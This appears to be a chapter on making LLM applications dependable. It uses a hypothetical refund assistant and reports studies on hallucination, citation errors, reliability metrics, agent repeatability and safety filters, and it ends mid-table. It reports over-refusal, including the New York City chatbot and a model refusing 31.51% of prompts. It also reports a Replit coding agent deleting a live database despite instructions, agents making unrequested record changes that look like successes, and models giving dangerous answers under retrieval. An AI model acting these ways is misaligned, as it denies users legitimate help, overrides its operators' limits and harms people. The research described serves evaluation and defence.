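An outdated document is harder to notice. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The model presents it as current, the technician follows it, and no single part of the system appears to have failed. The refund assistant would make the same mistake if it found last year's returns policy. The retailer can remove old policies from the search, or label each one with the dates it covers and have ordinary code choose the version that applied on the day of the order. Checking the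 answer against the retrieved passage will not catch this error, because the two will agree.

### Answering only from the passage

To discourage the model from filling gaps from memory, the system prompt can tell it to use only the retrieved passages and to say so when they do not contain the answer. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured how well 35 open-weight models stay within the documents they are given. Roig filled a database with invented facts and generated documents from it, so the correct answers were known in advance and a program could score the responses. Some questions deliberately asked about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, or about details that a document leaves out.

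With about 32,000 tokens of documents (a token is a word or part of a word), the best model, GLM 4.5, invented an answer to 1.19% of the trap questions. Other leading models did so 5–7% of the time, and the median model about 25%. These are best cases, because Roig chose the most favourable settings for each model. If 500 of the refund assistant's 10,000 monthly conversations involved a question the policy does not cover, the assistant would invent about six answers a month at a rate of 1.19%, and 125 at 25%.

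A model that is good at finding facts may still be bad at detecting when one is missing. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of questions about a single document but invented answers to 53% of the trap questions. The retailer therefore needs to test the assistant on questions its documents don't cover as well as those they do.

Models invented answers more often when they were given longer documents. At 200,000 tokens, every model that Roig tested invented answers to more than 10% of the trap questions, and the rate for GLM 4.6 rose from 7% to 70%. This is a reason to give the model a few relevant passages instead of the whole policy manual. Companies often lower the "temperature", a setting for randomness, hoping to get more factual answers. In Roig's tests, the lowest temperature gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of cases, but a higher temperature led to fewer invented answers in 53%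 of cases.

The study is a limited guide for the retailer because it included no closed commercial models, its documents were simpler than real policies, and it gave the models the documents directly, so it did not measure search errors. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) included commercial models, which explored databases such as company filings and hospital records and reported their findings. On average, 4.08% of the findings from Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not follow from the data, compared with 0.85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.61% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures are lower than most of Roig's partly because they measure something different. They count true statements that the model could not have learned from the data, and the test did not try to trap the models with unanswerable questions. For a retailer, a statement that was true when the model learned it, such as last year's returns deadline,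 may now be false.

An instruction to stay within the passage also doesn't prevent the model from misreading it. Even GLM 4.5 got about 2% of the single-document questions wrong. The refund assistant might, for example, count 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date required by the policy.

### Citing sources

A citation lets a reader check a claim, but a model can invent the citation too. Pan and colleagues describe a report that the consultancy Deloitte Australia prepared for the Australian government. The report cited works that do not exist and included a fabricated quotation from a court. Deloitte later agreed to repay part of its fee.

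The theory that models mainly get rare facts wrong does not easily explain why they invent references, since authors, publishers and libraries mention most publications many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, the remedy is to look references up. A program can check that a cited document exists, and the refund assistant can avoid inventing references if the model can choose only from the numbered passages it has received.

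That leaves real sources that do not support the claim. Fan and colleagues counted the two kinds of failure separately for their questions about research papers:

| Model | Reference wrong or invented | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking, from memory | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, from memory | 38.6% | 83.9% |
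| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Web search removed most of the bad references but far fewer of the unsupported claims. One reason is that many research papers are PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. The refund assistant should do better because it has the full text of its policies. However, a correct link is still weak evidence of a correct answer, as when Air Canada's chatbot linked to a page that contradicted what it had told the customer.

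Errors can also carry over from one reply to the next, because the model reads the whole conversation each time. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in the models' first replies reappeared later in the conversation. If the refund assistant misstates a deadline early on, the retailer's code should correct the statement or remove it from the text the model reads next.

### Checking each claim

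Before sending a reply, the application can split it into claims and compare each with its source. Suppose the assistant is about to tell the owner of the coffee grinder, "Your grinder arrived 12 days ago, which is within our 30-day limit for damaged goods, so we will refund $80 to your card." Ordinary code can compare the 12 days, the $80 and the card with the order record. An LLM judge can compare the 30-day limit with the policy passage. If a claim doesn't match its source, the application can generate a new reply or pass the case to a person.

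This catches many misread passages and many correct citations attached to wrong claims, but it misses some because the judge can misread too. Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduate students to check just over 120 claims by hand, which took about ten hours. The LLM judge's verdict matched the students' joint verdict on whether the reference was right for 97.0% of claims, and on whether the source supported the claim for 87.9%. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of claims in the second, harder task, so some of the disagreement reflects cases that people also find difficult. The sample came from only ten answers about research papers, so a retailer would need to repeat the check on its own policies.

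A claim checker also checks only what the reply contains, so it can miss an exception that the reply leaves out. If the policy gives 30 days for damaged goods but a later paragraph excludes clearance items, every claim in a reply about a clearance grinder might match its source passage even though the decision is wrong. For rules with exceptions like this, the retailer can write the conditions in code and use the model only to collect the facts.

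### Declining to answer

An assistant that declines to answer when it is unsure gives fewer wrong answers, provided it can tell which answers are doubtful. One simple method is to generate two answers independently and decline if they disagree. When Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, while its correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, and its correct answers from 49% to 42%. Both models therefore scored worse on accuracy alone, but they score better if a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct answer gains.

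Disagreement between a model's answers to the same question is a useful warning sign that it is guessing, because guesses tend to vary. It does not reveal errors caused by an outdated policy page, because the model can read that page each time and repeat the wrong answer.

An application can also decline requests it should have served, which is called over-refusal. This can make it look more reliable than it is. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names among the packages it mentioned but the lowest share of responses containing an invented name, largely because it refused 31.51% of the prompts. The retailer should therefore report wrong answers as a share of the questions answered, alongside the share of questions declined.

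### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand city rules. In 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY, two non-profit newsrooms, tested it and found that it gave illegal advice. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it told employers they could take a share of workers' tips, suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and said that shops could refuse cash, which city law had forbidden since 2020.

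The responsible commissioner, Kevin Kim, had mentioned the Air Canada case on a panel, and The Markup (2024) quotes him as saying that government could not "lose that kind of trust even one time". The city nevertheless kept the chatbot online while it worked on the errors. THE CITY (2024) reported that the page now told users to double-check answers through the links provided and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. Such a disclaimer does not correct any answers, and it removes much of the reason for using the chatbot, which was to save business owners from looking up the rules themselves.

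The city improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take, but two years later the chatbot still gave wrong answers and refused too many questions. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) cites the technology office's own review of 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered. The chatbot failed to answer 23 of them, including one about who the mayor was. When auditors asked about disposing of business waste, it replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response.

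The technology office said that over 95% of the chatbot's answers were accurate. The auditors objected that it had not divided by the number of questions asked. By that measure, they put accuracy in August 2025 at between 84.8% and 92.7%. They also noted that 50 of the 70 users who rated an answer that summer were dissatisfied. These ratings are weak evidence, since users had asked more than 2,200 questions and unhappy people may be more likely to leave a rating. But the office instead counted complaints as a share of all responses, which treats everyone who said nothing as satisfied.

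Building the chatbot's foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings. By 4 February the city had taken it down.

### Passing the case to a person

A customer whose question the assistant declines still needs an answer. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow a principle from aviation and nuclear power: a system should recognise when it is likely to fail and hand over. Pan and colleagues would count a justified handover as a success when measuring reliability. The refund assistant could hand over to a person when the search finds no close match, when two answers disagree or when a claim fails its check.

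Suppose these signals send 800 of the 10,000 monthly conversations to staff, at $5 each, or $4,000 a month. If the 800 include half of the 200 decisions that the assistant would have got wrong, and staff get them right, the handovers prevent $8,000 of errors. If the signals were no better than chance, the 800 would include only 16 of the wrong decisions, and the retailer would spend $4,000 to prevent $1,280 of errors.

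Staff can correct the assistant's misreading of a policy if they see the customer's message, the order and the policy itself, but they may repeat the mistake if they see only the assistant's summary. They will also confirm a wrong refusal if they look up the same out-of-date page. If no page covers the question, they can ask whoever sets the policy, and the retailer can add the answer to its documents.

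## Measuring whether an application behaves dependably

If an early version of the refund assistant gets 80% of its test cases right, that average does not show whether it will decide a case correctly again tomorrow, whether it will make the same decision when a customer words the request differently, or whether it can tell which cases it is getting wrong. The average also counts a wrong $80 refund and a leaked address as one failure each. New York City's auditors found that the city's chatbot answered inconsistently when questions were repeated or reworded.

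Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measure dependability separately from accuracy. They studied how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car making judge reliability, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They split these into 12 measures, each scored from 0 to 1 (best).

### Getting the same result again

To measure consistency, testers run each task several times and record p, the share of runs that succeed. Then:

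outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Two hypothetical versions of the refund assistant are each tested on ten tasks, each a different kind of request. The steady version always solves eight tasks and never the other two. Every task scores 1, so its outcome consistency is 1. The erratic version solves every task with probability 0.8, so each task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

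| | Steady version | Erratic version |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Tasks solved five times running | 80% | 33% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |

The steady version is usually easier to deploy. Suppose it fails on gift orders and partial refunds, which each make up a tenth of the 10,000 monthly conversations. The retailer's code can recognise both and send them to staff, which costs $10,000 a month at $5 each, and the assistant decides the other 8,000 correctly. The erratic version also makes 2,000 wrong decisions, but they could occur in any conversation, so staff would have to review all 10,000 at a cost of $50,000. Customers can also exploit the erratic version by repeating a request. Someone with an invalid claim who asks five times has a 67% chance of at least one wrong approval.

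This advantage depends on the failures sharing a feature that code can detect beforehand. The erratic version can also be the better choice when there is a reliable way to check its outputs. For example, a programmer can generate five solutions and keep one that passes the tests, but few refund decisions have such a check.

High consistency can also mean that the assistant fails the same customers every time. An assistant that failed every task would still score 1, so the score means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

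Five runs give only a rough estimate. If the assistant solves a task 90% of the time, it has a 59% chance of solving it in all five runs, and still a 12% chance of solving it in all 20 if the task is run 20 times. Runs that agree by chance also raise the consistency score. With five runs per task, the erratic version would score about 0.49 on average instead of its true 0.36.

The researchers explain on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where they publish their results, that the formula in their first draft had the opposite fault and overestimated the variation between runs. It gave a score of 0 to any task whose runs did not all have the same result, even one with four successes out of five. Four readers independently spotted the mistake, and the final version uses the formula above.

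A tester also has to choose between adding tasks and repeating the same ones. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes variation between repeated runs from differences between tasks. For the steady version, running 100 tasks five times gives no better estimate of average accuracy than running them once, because every repeat gives the same result. For the erratic version, the 500 runs are as informative as 500 separate tasks. A retailer needs some repeats to find out which kind of assistant it has.

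Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent takes similar steps in a similar order, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. Similar steps make an agent easier to audit, and steady costs make it easier to budget for. The owner of the coffee grinder, however, cares more about getting the same decision.

### Coping with rewording and faults

For robustness, testers change the conditions and compare the results:

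robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1

An application should handle a refund request the same way however the customer words it. "My grinder arrived with a cracked lid and I would like a refund" and "grinder lid cracked, money back pls" are the same request. An agent whose accuracy falls from 75% to 63% when testers reword its tasks scores 0.84, the second figure divided by the first.

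The researchers test two other kinds of change in the same way. The first is a technical fault, such as an order database that does not respond. A robust assistant tries again or passes the case to a person, while a fragile one might tell the customer that the order does not exist. The second is a change of format that keeps the same meaning, such as when a database changes its dates from "2025-01-15" to "Jan 15, 2025".

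### Knowing when it is likely to be wrong

Predictability depends on how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. After each task, the testers ask the agent how confident it is, from 0 to 100, and sort the tasks into bands by the answer. Calibration compares confidence with accuracy in each band:

calibration = 1 − sum over bands of (n ÷ N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here n is the number of tasks in the band and N is the total number of tasks. Suppose the assistant is 90% confident on 60 tasks and gets 75% of them right, and is 70% confident on 40 tasks and gets 65% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so its calibration is 1 − (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.89.

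Good calibration does not mean that the assistant can pick out its own mistakes. If it is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence on every case, its calibration is perfect, but the retailer learns nothing about which cases to send to staff. Discrimination measures this ability. Testers pair every success with every failure:

discrimination = share of pairs in which the success has the higher confidence

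Random confidence figures would score about 0.5. An assistant can discriminate well even when its figures are all too high, so the retailer can still send the least confident fifth of cases to staff.

The researchers base the overall predictability score on the Brier score, which is affected by both properties. They square the difference between confidence and result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), average the squares over all tasks and subtract that average from 1. The assistant that always states 80% would score 0.84, so an assistant can get a fairly high predictability score with no discrimination.

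### Why safety has its own score

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly, for how often an agent breaks the rules of its task and how much damage results. An LLM judge reads the record of each task and looks for violations. The worst violation in a task counts as 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. Then:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

If the assistant breaks a rule in 4% of conversations, with an average severity of 0.5, it scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98.

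The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The researchers leave safety out because severe violations are rare, and an average would hide them. Suppose the refund assistant reveals someone's address in 1% of conversations and breaks no other rule. It would leak 100 addresses a month and still score 0.99 for safety. If its other three scores were 0.80, including safety would raise the average to about 0.85. The researchers therefore treat safety as a separate, hard constraint.

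*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies the same measures to finance but does not combine any of them into one score. It also calls for firms to set minimum acceptable results before testing, so that a firm cannot choose limits its agent has already met.

### What tests of 15 models found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. In tau-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers who want refunds, changes or cancellations, which is much closer to the refund assistant's work. The researchers used only 26 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

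Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned the randomness setting to zero, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic. In other runs, they changed data formats, injected faults into 20% of calls to tools and other services, or reworded each task in five ways, with typos and abbreviations.

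**Consistency** remained a problem, as agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They usually chose the same kinds of action but varied the order, and on GAIA the amount of computation they used differed widely between runs. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of approaching a task.

**Robustness** was high for faults and format changes but uneven for rewording. On tau-bench, most leading models lost little accuracy when the wording changed. Several lost much more on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a different web search. The tau-bench result is fairly encouraging for a refund assistant with a small set of tools. The fault test was mild, though, because each fault was followed by up to three retries, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about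 2% of calls still failed after retries.

**Predictability** improved in that newer models, especially Claude models, were better calibrated than older ones, which were often confident about tasks they had failed. Discrimination improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some recent models did worse than older ones. Even on tau-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance for choosing which results to accept. The most accurate of the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker solved 80.0% of tasks but scored 0.54 for discrimination. Its Brier-based score was 0.81, lower than the 0.84 it would have earned by stating 80% confidence every time. The retailer should therefore not rely on the assistant's own confidence to decide which refunds go to staff.

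**Safety** improved too, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. On tau-bench, the judge looked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missed identity checks and customers persuading the agent to break its policy. Severe violations were rare. The most common violation across all the models was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a good reason for a retailer whose assistant can issue refunds to have ordinary code calculate the amount.

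The researchers conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The tracker's figures support this less clearly than the wording suggests, because reliability scores start high. The agent at the bottom of the table solved 16.7% of tasks but still scored 0.69 for reliability, partly because it failed consistently. The top score was 0.87, so the gap to a perfect score more than halved, from 0.31 to 0.13. The individual measures are more useful to a deployer than the overall score.

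The study has other limits. On a set of 26 tasks, one task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points. The researchers ran the models with only one design of surrounding software for each set of tasks, and another design could give different results. LLM judges also make mistakes. The researchers set randomness to zero, which may make agents seem more consistent than they would be in products that use a higher setting. The tests left out deliberate attacks.

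Mistakes in the test materials can also distort the results. When the researchers removed the faulty tau-bench tasks, calibration improved markedly, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. They also found that agents could get GAIA's answers, for example from a file in the agent's own working folder or from copies online, and blocked this access for the final version. A retailer that writes its own test cases should check the expected answers before concluding that the assistant made a mistake.

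### Results from newer models

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that shows more clearly how often models succeed repeatedly. Each model attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each, talking to a simulated customer and using tools to change records. The tasks covered retail (such as refunding part of an order), travel, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consultancy. An attempt passed only if the database ended in exactly the right state, with no unwanted changes. For a few tasks, the final reply also had to meet certain requirements.

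| Model | Average success | Tasks solved all 20 times | Solved sometimes | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 70 | 215 | 222 |

GPT-6 Astra resembles the steady version of the refund assistant, and GPT-5.4 resembles the erratic one. GPT-5.4 had the higher average, but GPT-6 Astra had almost twice as many tasks that it solved every time. A retailer might do better with GPT-6 Astra if it could recognise the tasks that the model never solves and send them to staff, but it would choose GPT-5.4 if it compared only the averages.

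Retail was the easiest of the five areas, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 80.7% of attempts there. The simulated customers were also easier to deal with than some people who write to a refund assistant, because they stayed patient, kept to one goal and did not deliberately misstate facts. Their wording varied between attempts, so the results reflect variation in the conversation as well as in the model's behaviour.

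Programming tests show a similar trade-off. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. But Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1's scores varied most between runs of the same task, yet its total score was the most stable because the differences cancelled out across tasks. A stable total is therefore no evidence that each customer would get the same result.

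A single successful run can also mislead because the application may not repeat it. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated tasks for which a result was already on record. Some recorded passes did not repeat, as one would expect if luck had contributed to them. Of 24 tasks that one Claude Sonnet model passed at least once in five repeats, it passed only 12 every time. A supplier's demonstration is also a recorded pass, so the retailer should ask to see the same refund request run again.

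### Will better models make this unnecessary?

Someone could object that these measurements are needed only temporarily. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and 100% confidence would be justified for every answer. If accuracy keeps rising, the other measures should improve without separate work.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds for a perfect model but say that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the steady and erratic versions do. High accuracy on one set of wordings also does not guarantee high accuracy on another. The researchers expect harder tests to keep exposing errors as models improve.

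In *New Paper*, an essay about the first draft of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that for agents working alone in high-stakes settings, reliability would stop being a separate concern only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They doubt that LLM-based agents are on course for this. If the straight-line trend in their data continued, agents would be perfectly reliable within three years. But they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take about as much work as going from 90% to 99%. They say this expectation could be wrong.

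The results from Li and colleagues give the objection some support. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 285 tasks at least once, and 25% of those every time. Claude Opus 5 solved 401 at least once, and 60% of those every time. The more capable model was therefore also much more repeatable, by a wider margin than the small gains in the Princeton study would suggest. But accuracy and repeatability do not always rise together. GPT-5.6 Sol's average accuracy of 61.9% was higher than GPT-6 Astra's, but it solved only 82 tasks all 20 times, compared with 231 for GPT-6 Astra.

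The accuracy required also depends on the harm an error would cause. At 99.9%, the refund assistant would make ten wrong decisions a month, worth $800, and the retailer could probably accept them even if nobody could predict which ones. Ten disclosed addresses a month would be unacceptable. The objection may therefore hold for small refunds well before it holds for personal data. Repeated runs also cost little compared with discovering the difference after it has affected customers.

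Greater dependability is not always worth having. A tool that suggests advertising slogans would be useless if it produced the same one every time. Dependability requirements can also be looser when a person reviews each output before it takes effect.

### What reliability engineering adds

Engineers who work on aircraft or power stations define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues do not apply this definition directly to AI agents in general, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what tasks an agent will be given or how its environment will change. The retailer can come much closer to applying it to a refund assistant, which has a narrow job. The retailer already has a risk list, a restricted domain and a limit on wrong refusals, so it mainly needs to add a period, such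 as three months.

Pan and colleagues say that such a claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence from the exact configuration in use. They also want every failure count to be reported with a measure of use. Their analysis of self-driving car tests in California shows why. Between December 2017 and November 2019, human drivers had to take over, or the system switched itself off, 224 times in Waymo's cars and 58 times in Zoox's. But Zoox's rate per thousand miles was about seven times Waymo's. Similarly, 40 complaints about the refund assistant in December and 20 in June could reflect the same error rate if December had twice as many conversations.

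Pan and colleagues add two concerns to the four from Princeton. Governability is whether people can audit and constrain a system over time. Recoverability is whether they can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure, and how long that takes. Suppose the assistant issues 200 refunds a day and a software fault makes it pay each one twice. The business loses another $16,000 every day until somebody notices. Two assistants with the same failure rate could therefore cause very different losses if one has an alarm for duplicate payments and the other relies on a monthly review.

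The severity of failures is also heavy-tailed, according to Pan and colleagues, meaning that most failures do little damage and a few do an enormous amount. In one example from the Princeton study, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Heavy tails make averages from small samples unreliable. If 999 failures in 1,000 cost $80 and one costs $50,000, the true average is about $130. But a sample of 200 failures has an 82% chance of missing the expensive one, in which case its average would be $80. The Princeton severity scale cannot capture such differences either, because a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one. The retailer would have to look for the worst failures deliberately, by testing the conditions most likely to cause them.

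Engineers are also careful not to assume that a safeguard fails independently of the model it checks. If the assistant makes a wrong decision in 2% of cases and a second model misses 10% of wrong decisions, multiplying the two gives an error rate of 0.2%. This estimate holds only if the second model is no more likely to miss the assistant's errors than other errors. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. If both models misread the same clause in the returns policy, the second will approve the wrong decisions that result.

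Finally, testers need to examine each step of a task as well as the result. An assistant might refund a customer the correct $80 but skip the identity check because the customer mentioned the order number. A fraudster who guessed an order number could get a refund the same way. Pan and colleagues would also count a correct answer based on an invented premise as a failure, although a model's written reasoning does not always show how it actually reached its answer.

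Evaluators need to check a task's final effect as well as the steps that led to it. Li and colleagues analysed 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent had made a change with a tool, received no explicit error in the last tool response and ended the conversation normally. Anyone reading only the closing message and the last few steps would have taken these attempts for successes. In 43% of the failures, the database contained a change that nobody had asked for. To catch such failures, the retailer has to check after each test conversation that its order and payment records contain what they should.

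## Filtering harmful and off-limits output

The refund assistant can keep every order and payment record correct and still send an unacceptable reply. It might insult a customer or explain how to make a poisonous gas from cleaning products. It might also advise someone to sue a manufacturer, which many applications allow but this retailer has ruled out.

### Layers that shape a reply

Suppose the owner of the cracked coffee grinder asks whether to sue its manufacturer. The developer has trained the model to refuse some requests, such as requests about bombs. But developers train one model for many purposes, and most people who ask about suing a manufacturer want an answer, so the model will probably give one.

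The retailer can forbid legal advice in the system prompt, which costs almost nothing and takes minutes to change. This works better for ordinary requests than for those worded to get around the rule. *COMPASS*, by Choi, Lee and colleagues, tested models on 5,920 questions about what companies in eight industries allow and forbid. The models handled over 95% of the allowed requests properly, but they refused only 13–40% of the forbidden requests written to evade the rules.

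The retailer can also add filters, which are guardrails that read text. An input filter checks the customer's message before it reaches the model. It can stop a request before the retailer pays for a reply, but it can only predict from the question what the reply would contain. The question "What can I do if the manufacturer ignores me?" might lead to a phone number or to a legal strategy. An output filter checks the draft reply itself, but the customer has to wait for the check. An application that displays its replies word by word must either hold the text back until it has been checked or risk withdrawing it halfway through.

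When a filter flags something, the application can send a fixed reply that staff wrote in advance, such as "I can't advise on legal action, but I can help with your refund." A lawyer can approve the wording once, and the reply will never contain an invented deadline. But it can be badly out of place, for example if the customer only mentioned that a neighbour was suing somebody.

These layers check what the assistant tells people. Later sections cover the other checks needed for instructions planted in documents and for actions such as payments.

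### Trained classifiers and models that read a policy

Most filters are either trained classifiers or models that are given a written policy. To build a trained classifier, a company collects thousands of texts, has people label them as acceptable or unacceptable, and trains a model to reproduce the labels. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier isn't given the policy that the labellers followed and has to infer it from their decisions. Such a classifier is fast and cheap to run, but if the retailer decides to allow general information about consumer rights while still forbidding legal advice, the retailer needs new examples and has to retrain the classifier.

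OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is an open-weight model that takes the written policy and the text to check. It works out whether the text breaks the policy, then gives a verdict with its reasoning. The retailer can change the rule by editing a sentence, and staff can read the reasoning when a verdict looks wrong. The model suits a company that has few labelled examples or whose rules change often.

The reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of its recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. It also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than the reasoning model. On some subjects, OpenAI therefore uses a small, fast classifier to pick out texts that might be a problem, and the slower reasoning model reads only those. In some cases the slower model checks a reply after it has been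 sent. This avoids a delay, but the user may read a harmful reply before the check finishes.

*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured how long filters take to review an agent's actions. An LLM trained as a judge averaged 4.80 seconds per task and the paper's faster design averaged 1.33 seconds. The researchers saw no policy violations with either. A customer waiting for a refund might accept an extra five seconds once, but probably not after every message.

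A filter that accepts a written policy does not necessarily follow it. *LPG* (2026) describes a test in which researchers took texts that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". A small general-purpose model, Qwen3-4B, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to enforce custom policies, did so in only 36%. It seems to have often enforced rules it had learned in training, regardless of the policy. The retailer can run the same test before buying a filter, by deleting the ban on legal advice from the policy and checking whether the filter stops flagging legal advice.

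### Retrieval can weaken a model's refusals

Developers usually test whether a model refuses harmful requests by giving it the requests alone. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) examines whether a model that does well on such tests is still safe when it answers from documents. The researchers put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. Each model answered once from memory and once with the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia, which it had to use as its only source. Another model judged whether the replies were unsafe.

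Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe replies with the documents. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe replies rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, or from about 17 questions to about 514, and the replies went from covering 7 of the researchers' 16 categories of harm to covering all 16.

Dangerous material in the documents explains only a small part of the rise. The five paragraphs contained no harmful answer to the question in 94.7% of cases, and these cases accounted for 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe replies. The model replied unsafely more often when a paragraph did contain harmful material (31.5% of the time, compared with 7.9%), but cases without it were 18 times as common.

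The researchers read some of these replies and found that models had put harmless information to harmful use. For example, a passage about police using GPS trackers became advice on evading a pursuit. Models also added dangerous details from memory, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that models fail to refuse these requests because summarising documents differs so much from the situations in safety training, but they did not test this explanation directly.

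The effect varied greatly between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of unsafe replies barely changed, from 0.3% when it answered from memory to 0.7% when it was given harmless documents. Gemma-7B also looked safe, but partly because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs it had received.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the possible causes by asking five small open-weight models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, and with random harmless documents.

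All five models gave the most unsafe replies when a document contained the answer. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, answered 41.3% of the harmful questions correctly with such a document, compared with 6.4% from memory. Random documents led to the fewest unsafe replies, so longer text alone does not weaken refusals.

The results with documents on the same topic are the closest check on the earlier study, and they only partly confirm it. Three models were about as safe as they were without documents, or safer, and Phi-4 was slightly less safe. Only Qwen-2.5-7B became clearly more harmful. In one reply, it stated that the documents lacked the information and then gave dangerous instructions from memory.

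The two studies used different models and questions, which may account for some of the difference. They also defined harmless documents differently. An and colleagues counted a set of paragraphs as safe unless both of their judge models found harmful material in at least one of them, but the passage about GPS trackers shows that such a set can still contain something useful to a criminal. Neither study covers the models that a retailer would probably choose today. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

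The case where a document contains the answer matters most for the retailer, because its product safety sheets may explain which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. If the assistant doesn't need these sheets to decide refunds, the retailer can leave them out of the search. It also has to test refusals on the finished application, because a model's safety ranking can change when it receives documents. Without documents, Qwen was the third safest of the five models, but it was the least safe when a document contained the answer.

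### Four filters and a list of financial risks

A filter can correct some of the model's failures, but only if it detects the harms on the company's own list. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, tested this at Bloomberg, a financial data company. Their risk list includes general categories, such as offensive language and personal data, and others derived from financial rules. "Misconduct" covers trading strategies that manipulate a price and the sharing of non-public information. "Impartiality" covers advice on what to buy or sell, price predictions and recommendations of brokers. A general-purpose filter isn't designed to flag "Should I buy SPY today?" (SPY is an investment fund), but the answer could break the rules a financial firm must follow.

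The questions came from four rounds of red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Trained annotators labelled 5,898 of the 10,400 questions as unsafe. The researchers then ran four open filters on them, first with each filter's original instructions and then with instructions that added the financial categories. They measured recall, the share of real violations that a filter catches, and counted any flag as a catch even if the filter gave the wrong reason. They also ran the filters on 649 ordinary business questions, none of which a filter should flag.

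| Filter and instructions | Recall, all unsafe questions | Recall, impartiality questions | Ordinary questions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, original | 7% | 1% | 0.0% |
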